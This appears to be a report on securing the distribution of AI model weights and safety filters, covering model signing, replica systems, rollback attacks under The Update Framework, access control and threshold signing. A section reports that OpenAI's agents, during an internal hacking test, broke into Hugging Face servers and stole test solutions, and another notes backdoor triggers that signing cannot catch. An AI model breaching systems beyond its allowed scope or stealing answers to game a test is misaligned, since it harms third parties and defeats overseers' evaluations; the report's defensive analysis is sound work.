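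In 2020, customers of the software company SolarWinds received malicious updates. Intruders had put their code into the company's build system, and SolarWinds had signed the result in the normal way. CoSAI cites the attack as an example of the danger of leaked keys, but better key storage would not have stopped it. CoSAI's advice to sign as early as possible and again at publication fits the case better. If a developer signs the weights as soon as training ends, any change made before publication will cause a mismatch between the two manifests.

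### Which companies sign their models

NVIDIA is the clearest adopter of model signing. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and that NGC was the first major model hub to offer signatures. In the description of its security practices, however, NVIDIA says only that signing has started and that complete coverage is the eventual goal.

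Signed models in NGC, such as a 131 GB version of Meta's Llama 3.1, have a "Signed" badge. The signature on that version shows that NVIDIA published the files, but a partner that wants proof of what Meta released would need a signature from Meta.

IBM signs its Granite models. It signed versions up to 4.2 with a Sigstore account, and signs versions from 5.0 onward with a certificate that leads back to DigiCert. IBM still calls model signing experimental. Red Hat publishes its own procedure for checking signatures on Granite models. HiddenLayer reported in 2025 that Google was prototyping model signing.

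It is not public whether OpenAI or Anthropic signs the weights it sends to cloud hosts or government sites. They could do so privately, and outsiders would have no use for a signature on an unpublished model.

Automatic checking is less common than signing. Sigstore proposed that hubs check each model on upload and show the result on the model's page, so that users could repeat the check or trust the hub. NVIDIA's software for running models automatically compares the hashes of downloaded files with a list of expected hashes, but users check the signature separately, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*. Comparing hashes detects a damaged download, but not an attack that replaces both the files and the list.

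Under NVIDIA's instructions, users download the model, its signature and the public certificate from NGC. An attacker who took over NGC could replace all three. A partner can guard against this by getting the certificate, or at least its fingerprint, through another channel. NVIDIA also recommends comparing the checking tool's hash with the expected one before installing the tool.

### Signed claims about training and testing

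The OMS signature supports a fairly simple statement: this developer approved these files. CoSAI's paper, which the coalition's governing board approved in September 2025, describes how developers and others could sign further statements about a model. It groups them into three categories:

- Integrity claims tie an identity to a model's hash. For example, a developer states that a certain hash belongs to its new model.
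- Provenance claims describe the model's origin. The developer might state which datasets and which earlier model it started from, and how it trained the new one.
- Property claims cover anything else about the model, such as an evaluator's statement that it reached a certain score on a certain test.

The signature proves who made a claim but not that the claim is true. CoSAI leaves recipients to decide whose claims to believe, and to trust a claimant less after a false one. A site can also write its own rules for software to enforce, such as refusing models trained on data the site does not trust.

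Property claims could also help when a developer changes a model during or after testing. If an institute signs its results together with the hash of the tested model, anyone with the released files can check whether the results apply to those files. An institute with only API access would have to trust the developer to report the correct hash.

CoSAI also describes three levels of maturity. At level 1, a developer signs the files but includes no information about their history. Level 2 adds links to the signatures of earlier models and other components, so that a partner can trace a fine-tuned model back to its original. At level 3, the signed statements also cover training, properties and compliance in a standard form that software can check.

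Current practice is mostly at level 1. The manifest format can hold more, but Sigstore describes the October 2025 version of the tool as listing only files and their hashes, with information about the model's properties planned for later. CoSAI expects organisations at different levels to work together for some time, so a site with strict rules will often receive models that lack the claims it wants to check.

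### Signatures from several reviewers

A partner may want more than the developer's own approval. In federated training, several institutions train one model together without sharing their raw data, and each site has to run someone else's software on its own sensitive data. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) recommends that publishers and reviewers sign this software, that a hub distribute it with the signatures, and that each site decide which reviewers it trusts.

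The company Flower Labs offers a preview of such a system. Flower (2026) gives the example of 100 hospitals that train a medical imaging model together. If each hospital inspects the software separately, they do the same work 100 times, and some will do it badly. If one central authority inspects it for everyone, all the hospitals have to trust that authority.

In Flower's system, a reviewer registers a public key, downloads the software, inspects it and signs it. The signature covers the software's hash and the time of signing, according to Flower's *Sign Hub Apps*. Each hospital keeps a list of trusted reviewers, and its machines block any software that no one on the list has signed. A signature applies to only one version, so an update needs a new review.

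This saves work, but when many hospitals trust the same reviewer, a careless review or the theft of the reviewer's key can expose all of them. There is also little evidence that the system works well. *From Pilots to Production* relies on a Flower presentation for this recommendation and doesn't report a trial, and two of its co-authors work for Flower Labs. Kotevska and colleagues acknowledge that there are no shared standards for the signatures or for expressing a site's rules.

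The approach could carry over to models, but a reviewer cannot tell what a model will do by reading its weights, as they could by reading software line by line. A reviewer's signature on a model would therefore mean that the reviewer had tested it, which makes the signature one of CoSAI's property claims. An institute might, for example, accept a filter model only with signatures from both the developer and a national laboratory that had tested it.

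Spoczynski and Melara worry that checking dozens of signatures could become a bottleneck. This seems unlikely if everyone signs the same manifest, because the site hashes the files only once and can then check each signature in a fraction of a second. A bottleneck is more plausible if each party signs a different dataset or component.

### What a valid signature does not show

A signature does not show that a model is safe. A model that helps users make weapons will still do so after it is signed. CoSAI states that signing does not inherently guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

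Signing also doesn't rule out planted behaviour. If an insider trains the model to respond to a secret trigger phrase before the developer signs it, every partner will receive the altered model with a valid signature. In arguing for signing, Google assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

A partner can still fine-tune its own copy, switch off the signature check and run the modified model. The developer's signature won't match its files, though the partner can sign them under its own name.

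The check also covers only the files on a disk, which may not be the ones used to answer users' questions. A cloud host could check a signed model and then run a cheaper one. A customer with only API access has no files to check. Attestation by the host's hardware can provide some evidence of what is running.

Finally, an old release keeps its valid signature after the developer has replaced it. A malicious distributor could therefore carry out a rollback attack by delivering last year's filter, with a flaw the developer has since fixed, and the OMS check would succeed. CoSAI writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, which is roughly true for partners that run the check, but a rollback attack uses an unaltered release.

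## How do many sites stay on the same version when only the developer may change it?

A partner site must be able to learn which version is current, or it cannot notice a rollback attack. It must also be able to fetch that version without being able to change it for anyone else. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published how they do this. The best-documented designs come from particle physics, software distribution and the car industry, and a developer could apply much of them to weights and safety artifacts.

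### One place to write

In a master-replica design, the developer writes new versions in only one place, the master copy. Each partner site runs a replica that regularly checks for a new version and downloads any it finds. Because replicas only pull updates, the developer needs no account on the partner's machines, and the partner gets no write access to the developer's machines.

Systems of this kind often store each file under its hash instead of an ordinary name. The toy file 3142 has the hash 25, so the store keeps it under the name 25. If the developer changes the file to 3152, the hash becomes 28, and the store adds the new file under that name without overwriting the old one, so a site cannot confuse the two versions. A site can also check any file by hashing it and comparing the result with the file's name.

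A catalogue maps ordinary names to hashes. The old catalogue contains the line "filter: 25". To publish the new filter, the developer signs a new catalogue with the line "filter: 28". Sites that have the new catalogue ask for file 28 and ignore file 25.

So a partner doesn't have to trust whoever runs the replica it downloads from. A dishonest operator can withhold files or hand out an old catalogue, but cannot make an altered file match a hash in a catalogue the developer signed. As with signatures, this doesn't stop a partner from altering its own copy.

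### Several places to write

Shared documents and many databases let several sites make changes. If a block list worked this way, an institute that discovered a new attack phrase at night could add it to everyone's list within minutes, and a site that lost its connection could keep editing and merge its changes later.

Changes made by different sites can conflict. For example, one institute might delete a line from the block list because it blocks too many harmless questions, while another makes the same line stricter. The system needs a rule for choosing between them, and a simple rule such as "the latest change wins" could silently remove a protection. The problem is worse when two sites each fine-tune the weights, because there is no dependable way to combine the two sets of weights into a model that behaves as both sites intended.

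Giving more sites write access also gives an intruder more ways in. If each of twelve sites has a 2% chance per year of losing its password to an intruder, and these events are independent, the chance that at least one site loses its password in a given year is about 22%. If all twelve sites can write, an intruder with any one of their passwords can change the filter everywhere.

A developer can keep some of the advantages by letting partners propose changes and publishing the ones it accepts. It can also let only one organization change each file. For example, a national laboratory might control changes to a nuclear block list, while the developer controls changes to everything else.

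### The CernVM File System

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has long used a master-replica system, the CernVM File System (CernVM-FS), to deliver scientific software to computing centres around the world. CernVM-FS's *Setting up a Replica Server (Stratum 1)* describes one protected server that accepts changes, called Stratum 0, and replica servers in Europe, the United States and Asia, called Stratum 1. Each computing centre also has a cache of files its machines have recently requested, and the machines have smaller caches of their own. These local caches answer the vast majority of requests.

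To publish a change, staff edit a writable copy on a dedicated machine. The software compresses the new and changed files and stores each under its hash, according to CernVM-FS's *Creating a Repository (Stratum 0)*. It also writes catalogues, which can list the hashes of both files and other catalogues, so the hash of the top catalogue fixes the contents of everything below it. CernVM-FS then applies the change either completely or not at all, so no site gets half an update.

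A CernVM-FS manifest is a short file that contains the top catalogue's hash, the collection's name and the time. The publisher has to sign only this file with the publishing key, however many files the collection contains.

Replicas check the master on a schedule. Each replica compares the new catalogue with what it already has to find the files it lacks, without requesting a full list, and verifies each file it downloads. All connections are outgoing, as MultiXscale (2023) explains in a tutorial, so sites do not have to open their firewalls to anyone.

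CernVM-FS's *Security Considerations* describes two keys. The publishing key signs the manifest and must be accessible on the publishing machine, where an intruder might be able to use it. The master key, which the document recommends keeping on a smart card, signs a list of the publishing keys that sites should accept. Sites receive the public half of the master key separately, for example with the software itself. When a site updates, it uses this public half to check the list, confirms that the key that signed the manifest is on it, checks the manifest's signature, and then checks the files against their hashes.

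If someone steals the publishing key, staff can take it off the list and sign a new list with the master key. The old list still includes the stolen key, so every list has an expiry date to keep sites from accepting it forever. This means someone has to sign a new list regularly, even if nothing has changed, or every site will stop accepting valid updates.

Updates reach users fairly quickly. According to CernVM-FS's *Implementation Notes*, a machine by default checks for a new catalogue after four minutes and waits about another minute before switching. The replica's schedule matters more, because a machine could be about 65 minutes behind if its replica checks the master once an hour.

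The documentation also describes problems that a developer would probably meet. If two replicas share one address, a machine may get the new catalogue from one and then request a file that the other has not received yet. The CernVM-FS documentation therefore advises sites to configure replicas separately or to keep the second one as a standby. Over time, a small percentage of files on a large replica can develop faults, so operators run a slow background check that covers each collection at most once every 30 days. CernVM-FS does not check a file for tampering again once it is in a machine's own cache, but a site would want that check each time it loads a safety filter.

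The biggest difference between CERN's problem and an AI developer's is that the developer has to keep its weights secret. CernVM-FS sends data unencrypted by default, and its documentation says it should only be used for public data, although operators can add encryption and logins. A developer could instead encrypt the weights once, copy the same encrypted files to every replica, and send each site the short key separately. An intruder at a replica then couldn't read the files without the key.

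### Time to reach twelve sites

A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to cross a link of ten gigabits per second if nothing else is using the link. A developer that sends it to twelve sites one after another needs 2 hours and 40 minutes. Sending it to all twelve at once takes just as long, and every site waits the full time because each gets only a twelfth of the link's capacity.

Regional replicas shorten distribution time. Suppose the developer sends the model to three replicas in turn, and each passes it to four sites over its own ten-gigabit link. The developer's link is busy for 40 minutes instead of 160. The last replica needs another 53 minutes to serve its four sites, so the last site has the model after about 1 hour and 33 minutes. If the developer sends the model to all three replicas at once and they forward each piece as it arrives, the last site has the model after about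 53 minutes.

For small updates, storing files under their hashes saves much more. Suppose the release also contains a two-gigabyte filter, and the developer changes only that. The new catalogue lists the same hashes for the weights, so each site keeps the weights it already has and downloads only the filter. The download takes 1.6 seconds per site, or about 19 seconds for all twelve, even without regional replicas.

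Even brief fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the model, so every large file gets a new hash and each site has to download the full terabyte again. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights as they are and store the changes in a small extra file, which a developer could send by itself.

### The Update Framework

A CernVM-FS machine does not replace the version in its cache with an older one, which stops the simplest rollback attack, but a new machine has no cached version to compare against. The documentation mentions an expiry date for the list of accepted keys but none for the manifest, so a malicious replica could presumably keep serving an old manifest with an up-to-date key list.

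The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for software updates, deals with these attacks more thoroughly. It divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys and signed file. TUF's *Roles and metadata* requires an expiry date on each of these files, and sites can refuse a file older than one they have already seen. Uptane, a standard that adapts TUF for cars, defines the roles in much the same way.

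| Role | What it signs | What this helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys that sites should accept for all four roles | Continued trust in a stolen key |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file | Altered files |
| Snapshot | Which versions of the targets lists belong together | Mixtures of files from different releases |
| Timestamp | Which snapshot is current, with an early expiry date | Hiding a new release |

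Suppose release 30 pairs model 7 with filter 12. The developer finds that filter 12 lets through some questions about poisons and publishes release 31, which pairs the same model with filter 13. An attacker who controls a replica wants sites to keep using filter 12.

The attacker could first try to give release 30 to a site that already has release 31. The site stores the version numbers of the signed files it has accepted, and it rejects the offered files because their version numbers are lower.

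The attacker can mount a freeze attack on a site that still has release 30 by withholding newer releases. Each time the site checks for updates, the replica returns the same response as the day before, with valid signatures. To limit this, the developer might sign a new timestamp file every day, each expiring after two days. The attacker cannot produce a new one, so the site can detect a problem within two days. It still won't have filter 13 and can't tell an attack from a broken connection, but its staff can contact the developer or try another replica. According to The Update Framework, a bad replica cannot prevent a site from getting updates through a good one.

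The snapshot matters when different teams sign different files. Suppose one team signs the list of models and another signs the list of filters, and release 40 introduces model 8 together with filter 20. An attacker could combine the new model list with the old filter list to try to make a site run model 8 with filter 19. Both lists are genuine, but the site rejects the combination because it does not match the snapshot.

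This division also allows one writer per file, because the targets role can delegate part of its job. A developer could let a national laboratory sign the nuclear block list and nothing else. A thief who stole the laboratory's key could damage that list but could not replace the model.

The keys for the four roles need different protection. The timestamp key signs every day, so it usually sits on a connected machine, where it is easier to steal. A thief with only that key could keep hiding release 31 from sites but could not make them accept an altered filter. The root keys sign rarely and can stay offline, and TUF can require several of their holders to sign together. This protection keeps the root keys available to replace any other key that is stolen.

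A thief with enough keys could also try to block future updates by publishing a release numbered one million. The genuine release 32 would then look like an attempt to return to an older version. Under TUF's specification, sites discard their stored timestamp and snapshot numbers when the root role replaces those keys, but a developer would have to notice the theft first.

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regular timestamps by far the most controversial part of the framework, because they address a fairly narrow threat. They also add the risk that if the machine that signs them is down for more than two days, honest sites will receive an expired file and may refuse to update or even to run. For an ordinary program, that risk may outweigh the benefit. The timestamps matter more for a filter with a known hole, because an attacker would want to hide the update from sites.

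The protection also depends on the software at each site. Cybersecurity Help lists a flaw in a Go implementation of TUF, which checked for rollback incorrectly in every role except root. An attacker could use the flaw to make sites install old, vulnerable software, which TUF is designed to prevent. A developer with many partners would have reason to supply the sites' update program and test it with outdated releases.

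### Different versions for different sites

TUF is mostly designed for cases where everyone should have the latest release. Partner sites may need different releases. An evaluator in the middle of a test should not receive a new model, and an institute testing a new filter should receive it before anyone else.

Car makers have a similar problem. A car contains many small computers from different suppliers, and the right software depends on the model and equipment. The update system Uptane therefore uses two sources of signed instructions, and a car installs an update only if both agree. The image repository lists all valid software, and the Director chooses from that list for each vehicle. *OTA Connect security*, from the mapping company HERE, explains that in the system HERE sells to car makers, the image repository uses offline keys and the Director uses online ones.

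An AI developer could divide the work in the same way. Its image repository would list releases 30, 31 and 32 with their hashes. Its Director would assign release 30 to an evaluator, release 31 to a cloud host and release 32 to the institute running a trial. The developer could then move a site to another release in seconds without using the offline keys.

An intruder who took over the Director could not get sites to install a fake release, because the image repository would not list it. The intruder could still assign a genuine but flawed release, such as filter 12, to every new site. Uptane's deployment guide covers preventing rollback after someone compromises the Director. The developer could also remove release 30 from the image repository, but that would make it invalid for everyone, and the evaluator could no longer reinstall the version it was testing.

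### One release from start to finish

Nobody designed these systems for AI models, but a developer could combine them. The release of filter 13 shows how that might work.

The developer first decides which model and filter belong together, because a filter that works with one model may not work with another. A filter that checks text answers is of little use if the next model can also produce images, and a filter trained on one model's conversations may miss dangerous answers that another model words differently. The developer might, for example, test filter 13 with model 7, then give the pair and its settings and standing instructions a single number, release 31. A site downloads and checks all the parts before switching to the new release, so it never runs a pairing that the developer didn't test.

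One site then tries the release for a few days while the others stay on release 30. If filter 13 wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand, a site that handles 10,000 harmless requests will see about ten of these mistakes. A fault that affects only one request in 100,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a trial of that size, so the trial will probably miss it. The choice of site also matters, because a cloud host's customers and a laboratory's physicists ask very different questions.

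During the trial, the other sites are still running a filter with a known hole. Anyone at the trial site who can read both the old and new filters may be able to work out what the developer fixed, and so learn how to attack the sites that haven't updated. For an urgent fix, the developer might shorten the trial to an hour or skip it.

If the trial goes well, the Director assigns release 31 to the remaining sites, which download the new filter at their next check. The developer can't tell from a pull system alone which sites have updated, so each site needs to report which release it is running. The developer then has to trust the report or ask for evidence from the site's hardware.

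Suppose the developer learns a week later that filter 13 crashes on long documents, and wants every site to return to filter 12 while it finds a better solution. It cannot announce release 30 again, because sites refuse lower release numbers, so it publishes release 32, which contains model 7 and filter 12. Sites that kept the old filter can switch without downloading anything large, because they already have a file with the right hash. Returning to filter 12 also brings back the weakness that filter 13 fixed, so the developer might add the dangerous questions to a block list in the same release.

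To withdraw model 7, the developer likewise publishes a release that omits it or includes an instruction to stop running it. Sites comply at their next check. With hourly replicas this could take more than an hour, so the developer would want to phone the sites as well. A partner with a usable copy of the weights can still ignore the instruction.

A site without a connection needs separate rules. A laboratory on an isolated network may receive updates once a month on physical media, so a timestamp that expires after two days would run out long before the next delivery. The developer could give this site a timestamp that lasts 45 days, but an attacker who intercepted a delivery could then hide an update for up to 45 days. The site and the developer also have to agree in advance whether, when the timestamp expires, the site stops running the model, which may interrupt important work, or keeps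 running it with filters that may be outdated. They might agree on a grace period during which only a few approved people can use the model.

When the site comes back, it can skip from release 30 to the current one and download only the files it lacks. Under TUF, however, it can't skip versions of the root file, because the holders of the old root keys have to approve the new ones. A site that missed three changes of root keys has to check all three in order.

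### Fixed versions for evaluators

An evaluator needs the model to stay the same throughout a test, because a result that mixes two versions may be wrong for both. Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 dangerous requests, gets ten dangerous answers and reports a rate of 1%. If the developer replaced the model halfway through, all ten answers might have come from the first 500 requests. The old version's rate would then be 2%, and the new version's might be close to zero.

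The Director assigns the evaluator one fixed version, or checkpoint, and leaves it in place until the test is over. The developer also has to keep that version's files, because master servers and replicas normally delete old files to save space. CernVM-FS, for example, recommends running this clean-up daily or weekly on replicas of collections that use it. An evaluator that wants to repeat the test two years later needs an agreement that the clean-up will skip its release.

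If the evaluator reports the release number and the hashes along with its results, readers can see what has changed since. Suppose it tested release 30, the public now uses release 31, and only the filter's hash has changed. Results about what the model can do without a filter still apply, but results about how often the safeguards fail do not. If the model's hash has changed too, both sets are out of date.

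A changed hash doesn't show how much has changed. The developer may have corrected one line in a settings file or retrained the model to be much better at chemistry. The evaluator could repeat a small, fixed part of the test on each new release and rerun the whole test if the answers differ noticeably. This works better for common behaviour than for rare failures, which a small test will probably miss.

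A site that keeps an old release also keeps its faults. The evaluator's copy of release 30 still has the filter that lets through questions about poisons, and more people may know about that fault after release 31. It would be sensible to let only the evaluation team use the old copy and keep it away from any service that customers can reach.

An evaluator with only API access cannot hash the model's files and depends on the developer not to change the version. The evaluator can send the same set of questions every day and look for changes in the answers, though a model's answers often vary a little by chance.

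### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Many developers publish their models through a hub instead of running their own servers. Hugging Face, the most widely used hub for open models, had a serious break-in in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged that its models had carried it out during an internal test of their hacking abilities. The incident gives some idea of what an intruder at a distributor might be able to access.

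Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and had checked its published software packages and found them clean.

Later accounts describe a wider intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's technical report in August, the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and taken full control of at least one. They had also downloaded four private code repositories. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face said in a longer report on 27 July that the agents had obtained write permissions, but that it had found no unauthorised change to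 its code and no unauthorised package that had reached users.

Dubach does not say which systems the write permissions covered, so it is unclear whether the agents could have changed published models. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents altered any models. That is reassuring, but the finding comes from the company's own investigation of its servers, with help from outside specialists. It also doesn't show that an intruder with the same access and a different goal would have failed to alter them.

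The agents were after solutions to the test they were taking, and OpenAI says they obtained them from Hugging Face's production database. According to *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to such tests. An evaluator that keeps a private test set on a hub has to consider this kind of loss. Signatures and replicas wouldn't prevent it, but encrypting the test set with a key the hub doesn't have would help.

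For published models, the danger from an intruder on the hub depends on where the developer keeps its signing keys. If the keys are never on the hub, the intruder can delete files or hide a new version but cannot make an altered model pass the signature check. Partners with such signatures could have checked their downloads on 16 July without waiting for Hugging Face to finish its investigation.

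## How is it decided who may read, run, change or pass on each item?

A developer with twelve partners and five kinds of item (weights, filter models, block lists, hazard databases and private test sets) has to decide whether each partner may read, run, change or pass on each kind. That makes 240 decisions, and every new partner adds another 20. If one decision in a hundred is wrong, there will be two or three mistakes among the 240. According to Hurel and colleagues, developers still make such decisions ad hoc for outside evaluators.

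### Roles for groups of partners

The developer can shorten the list by giving permissions to roles instead of to individual partners, which security engineers call role-based access control. Suppose the twelve partners are two government institutes, three national laboratories, three cloud hosts and four private evaluators. The developer might then fill in this table:

| Role | Weights | Filter model | Block list | Hazard database | Private test set |
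|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Run | Read, run | Read, run | Run | Run |
| National laboratory | Run | Run | Read, run | Read, run | Run |
| Cloud host | Run | Run | Run | – | – |
| Private evaluator | Run | Run | – | – | Run |

Running a block list or hazard database means checking something against it, and running a test set means submitting a model's answers for scoring. Filling in the table takes 80 decisions, and assigning the twelve partners to roles takes twelve more. Adding a thirteenth partner takes one more decision if it fits an existing role.

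Any permission missing from the table counts as refused. A forgotten entry then stops someone from working until they report it, whereas the opposite default could expose a hazard database without anyone noticing. Nobody in the table may change an item, because partners propose changes to the master copy and the developer publishes them. Listing permissions in the table doesn't enforce them on machines that a partner controls.

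Roles work less well when partners in the same group need different permissions. If one of the three laboratories owns the hazard database, that laboratory needs permission to change it, so the developer has to create a fifth role with a single member. If the developer also wants permissions to differ between cleared and uncleared staff, among three countries and among five projects, the original four roles become 4 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 120. At 20 decisions per role, the developer has to make 2,400 decisions, ten times as many as it started with.

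People also accumulate roles as they change projects. An evaluator's employee who moves from a chemistry project to a cybersecurity project gets the new role on the first day, because they can't work without it, but keeps the old one until somebody remembers to remove it.

### Rules based on attributes

Attribute-based access control replaces most of these roles with rules about facts, such as a person's employer, clearance, project and country. The software checks the facts each time someone makes a request. One rule might read as follows:

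*An employee of an approved evaluator may run release 31 without its filters if they work on the chemistry project, hold a current clearance, are in the UK or the US, and make the request before 30 November. They may not read, change or pass on the weights.*

If a chemist who meets these conditions changes projects on Tuesday, they will be refused access on Wednesday without anyone at the developer doing anything. To admit staff in Canada, the developer adds one country to the rule, whereas it would have needed 40 new roles if it had a separate role for every combination.

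Attribute rules are harder to audit than roles. With roles, the developer can check a list to see who may read the hazard database, but with attributes it has to apply the rule to every person, and the answer may be different the next day. A sensible compromise is to let a role set the most that a partner can ever do and use attributes to narrow this for each person. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which Hurel and colleagues describe, uses facts about people in a simpler way, by vetting cybersecurity researchers before they can use more permissive models.

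An access rule can use only facts that the system has. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

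This rule depended on only one attribute, the user's nationality, but a corporate customer's account may not even show which employee is using it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality.

### How partners identify their staff

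The developer can issue an account to every person who needs one, or it can let each partner vouch for its own people, which is called federated identity. For example, when an evaluator's employee opens the developer's service, the service sends them to the evaluator's login page. The evaluator checks their password and hardware key, then signs a short statement that this person works there on the chemistry project. The statement might expire after an hour. The developer's service checks the signature and applies its access rules to the facts in the statement.

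The main advantage of federated identity is that the partner usually knows first when someone leaves. Suppose the twelve partners have 25 users each, and a tenth of these 300 people leave their jobs every year. If the developer issues the accounts and partners take an average of 30 days to report a departure, two or three former employees will still have working accounts at any time. With federated identity, the partner closes the person's work account, as it would anyway, and their access to the model ends within the hour.

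However, an intruder who takes over a partner's login system can create fake employee identities. The developer can limit the damage by accepting only facts that the partner is in a position to know. For example, an evaluator can confirm that someone works for it, but a government should confirm the person's clearance. If a small academic group has weaker login security than the developer, accounts and hardware keys from the developer could be safer.

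Genomics has a working system of this kind that spans many institutes. Researchers need permission to use much human genetic data because it can reveal private facts about its donors. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international standards body, designed its Passport system so that each institute wouldn't have to investigate every applicant from scratch.

In this system a visa is a signed statement about a researcher, and a passport is the researcher's collection of visas. One type of visa gives the researcher's employer and position, and another records a committee's permission to use a particular dataset. Other types record that the researcher has accepted terms of use, that they are recognized as a genuine researcher, or that accounts at different institutions belong to the same person.

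Suppose a researcher in Toronto wants to use a dataset stored in Cambridge. Her university signs a visa confirming that she works there, and the committee responsible for the dataset signs another granting her access. A service called a broker collects the visas and passes them to the institute that stores the data. The institute's software checks the signatures and expiry dates, then grants or refuses access. The committee can make its visa depend on the university's, so that her permission lapses when she changes jobs.

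An AI developer could divide the work similarly. A government would sign the statement about a tester's clearance, the evaluator would sign the one about employment, and the developer would sign the one about the project. Like gated downloads, Passports provide no way to take back a dataset a researcher has already downloaded. No AI developer appears to have adopted Passports to control access to models.

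### Separate people for proposing, approving and publishing

The master copy needs stricter rules than the replicas, because a bad change to it reaches every partner. One common protection is separation of duties. For filter 13, an engineer proposes the new file, a colleague reviews and approves it, and a release manager publishes it. The publishing software blocks the release if the same person did more than one of these steps.

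The colleague's approval has to refer to the file's hash, because if it only names "filter 13", the engineer can replace the file afterwards under the same name. Once the colleague approves the file with hash 28, the release manager's software will reject any other file.

Two-party authorisation applies the same idea to a single act, such as exporting weights or deleting an old release. The NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on suggests rotating the people who approve such acts, because a fixed pair has more opportunity to collude. Rotation doesn't help much against carelessness, and someone who approves every request within ten seconds adds very little security.

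Both protections also depend on the software that counts the approvals, because an administrator who controls it may be able to approve a request in other people's names.

### Threshold signing

Threshold signing removes this weakness by requiring several people to help compute the signature. In the earlier example, the developer's private key was 7 and the signature for a file with hash 25 was 31. The developer can split the key into 3 and 4 and give each number to a different person. The first raises 25 to the power 3, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 16. The second does the same with the power 4 and gets 4. Multiplying 16 by 4 gives 64, and dividing that by 33 leaves a remainder of 31, the same signature as before. Nobody had to put the whole key on one computer to produce it.

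If the key is split between only two people, losing either share blocks every release. In a 3-of-5 scheme, any three of five people can approve a release, so the developer can still publish if two of them lose their shares. Five people can form ten different pairs, so the developer splits the key into ten parts, one for each pair, and gives each part to the three people outside that pair. Any three people then hold all ten parts between them, but a thief who steals two people's shares can't forge a release because the part for that pair is missing. Practical schemes get the same result with less to store.

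If each of the five people has a 5% chance per year of having their share stolen, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least three shares in the same year is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. However, the thefts may not be independent. If all five keep their shares on the same kind of device, one flaw in it could expose all the shares.

The signers also have to know what they are signing. If an intruder controls the computer that shows them the hash, three honest people may sign an altered filter. Each signer should therefore compute the hash on a separate machine.

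Threshold signing can produce an ordinary signature, so partners don't have to change their checking tools, but the signature doesn't show which three people signed. With The Update Framework's approach, sites count several separate signatures and can see who signed, but each site needs software that applies the rule.

### Joint control of weights by several institutions

Several institutions could also share control of the key that decrypts a set of weights. The toy file 3142 became 9708 when encrypted with the key 6. If one institution holds 9 and another holds 7, they can add their numbers and drop the ten to get 6, which opens the file. A thief who steals only the 9 learns nothing about the key, because the other number could be any digit from 0 to 9, which leaves every possible key equally likely.

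The threshold determines which holders can act without the others. If a developer, a British institute and an American institute each hold a share and any two shares are enough, the developer can't open the file alone, but the two institutes can open it without the developer. If all three shares are needed, any one holder can stop the file from being opened. This is a concern after the White House request of September 2026, because a government could just as easily tell an institute to withhold its share.

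Joint control also covers only the encrypted copy. The developer normally keeps other copies for its business, and once the institutions decrypt the file on an ordinary computer, whoever runs that computer can copy the weights. Joint control would therefore suit a copy stored at a partner site, or one that special hardware protects even during use, better than a model in daily commercial service.

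No developer is publicly known to have put a frontier model's weights under the joint control of several institutions. The closest published design, the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, recommends splitting cryptographic secrets or requiring several approvals for operations on weights, but within a single organisation.

### RUSI's controls for evaluators

Hurel and colleagues list controls that developers and private evaluators can use when access begins, while it lasts and when it ends. Before granting access, the developer would require an assessment of the evaluator's security. It would then apply least privilege, giving each person only the access their task requires. For example, the developer could build an interface that supports only one agreed evaluation.

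The contract sets an end date for access, and the passwords or tokens expire automatically. When the work finishes, the two sides go through a checklist and look for dormant accounts. Contracts can require evaluators to destroy data they no longer need, though the developer may be unable to confirm that they did.

The study divides its controls into technical, procedural and contractual ones. Developers are responsible for all the technical controls, and developers and evaluators share responsibility for all the contractual ones. They also share responsibility for the procedural controls, except those against capability reconstruction. The developer alone is responsible for these, which include reviewing patterns in an evaluator's queries.

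Sharing responsibility can leave gaps. When an evaluator's employee leaves, only the developer can close an account it issued, but it won't know about the departure unless someone tells it. The contract should specify who reports the departure and how quickly. Automatic expiry is a useful backstop, because an account that lasts 30 days closes even if nobody reports the departure.

The list has no separate entry for model manipulation, although the study describes write access as the riskiest kind. Some of the other controls would help prevent manipulation, such as confining fine-tuning to an isolated environment. The study calls for data on how well the controls work in practice.

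### Staff levels in the SL5 draft

The RUSI controls mostly concern accounts and contracts. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues deals more with people, giving every position in an organisation one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Outside developers' staff also get a level if they work on critical systems.

| Level | Vetting | What the access agreement includes |
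|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Detailed background form | Confidentiality and consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Detailed background form | Also reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form plus verified interviews with the person and referees | Also notice of travel and acceptance of dual authorisation |
| SenL-5 | Form plus verified interviews with the person and referees | Also special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

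The organisation repeats the vetting every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Monitoring also increases with the level, from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits to intensive monitoring of how custodians use the most sensitive systems.

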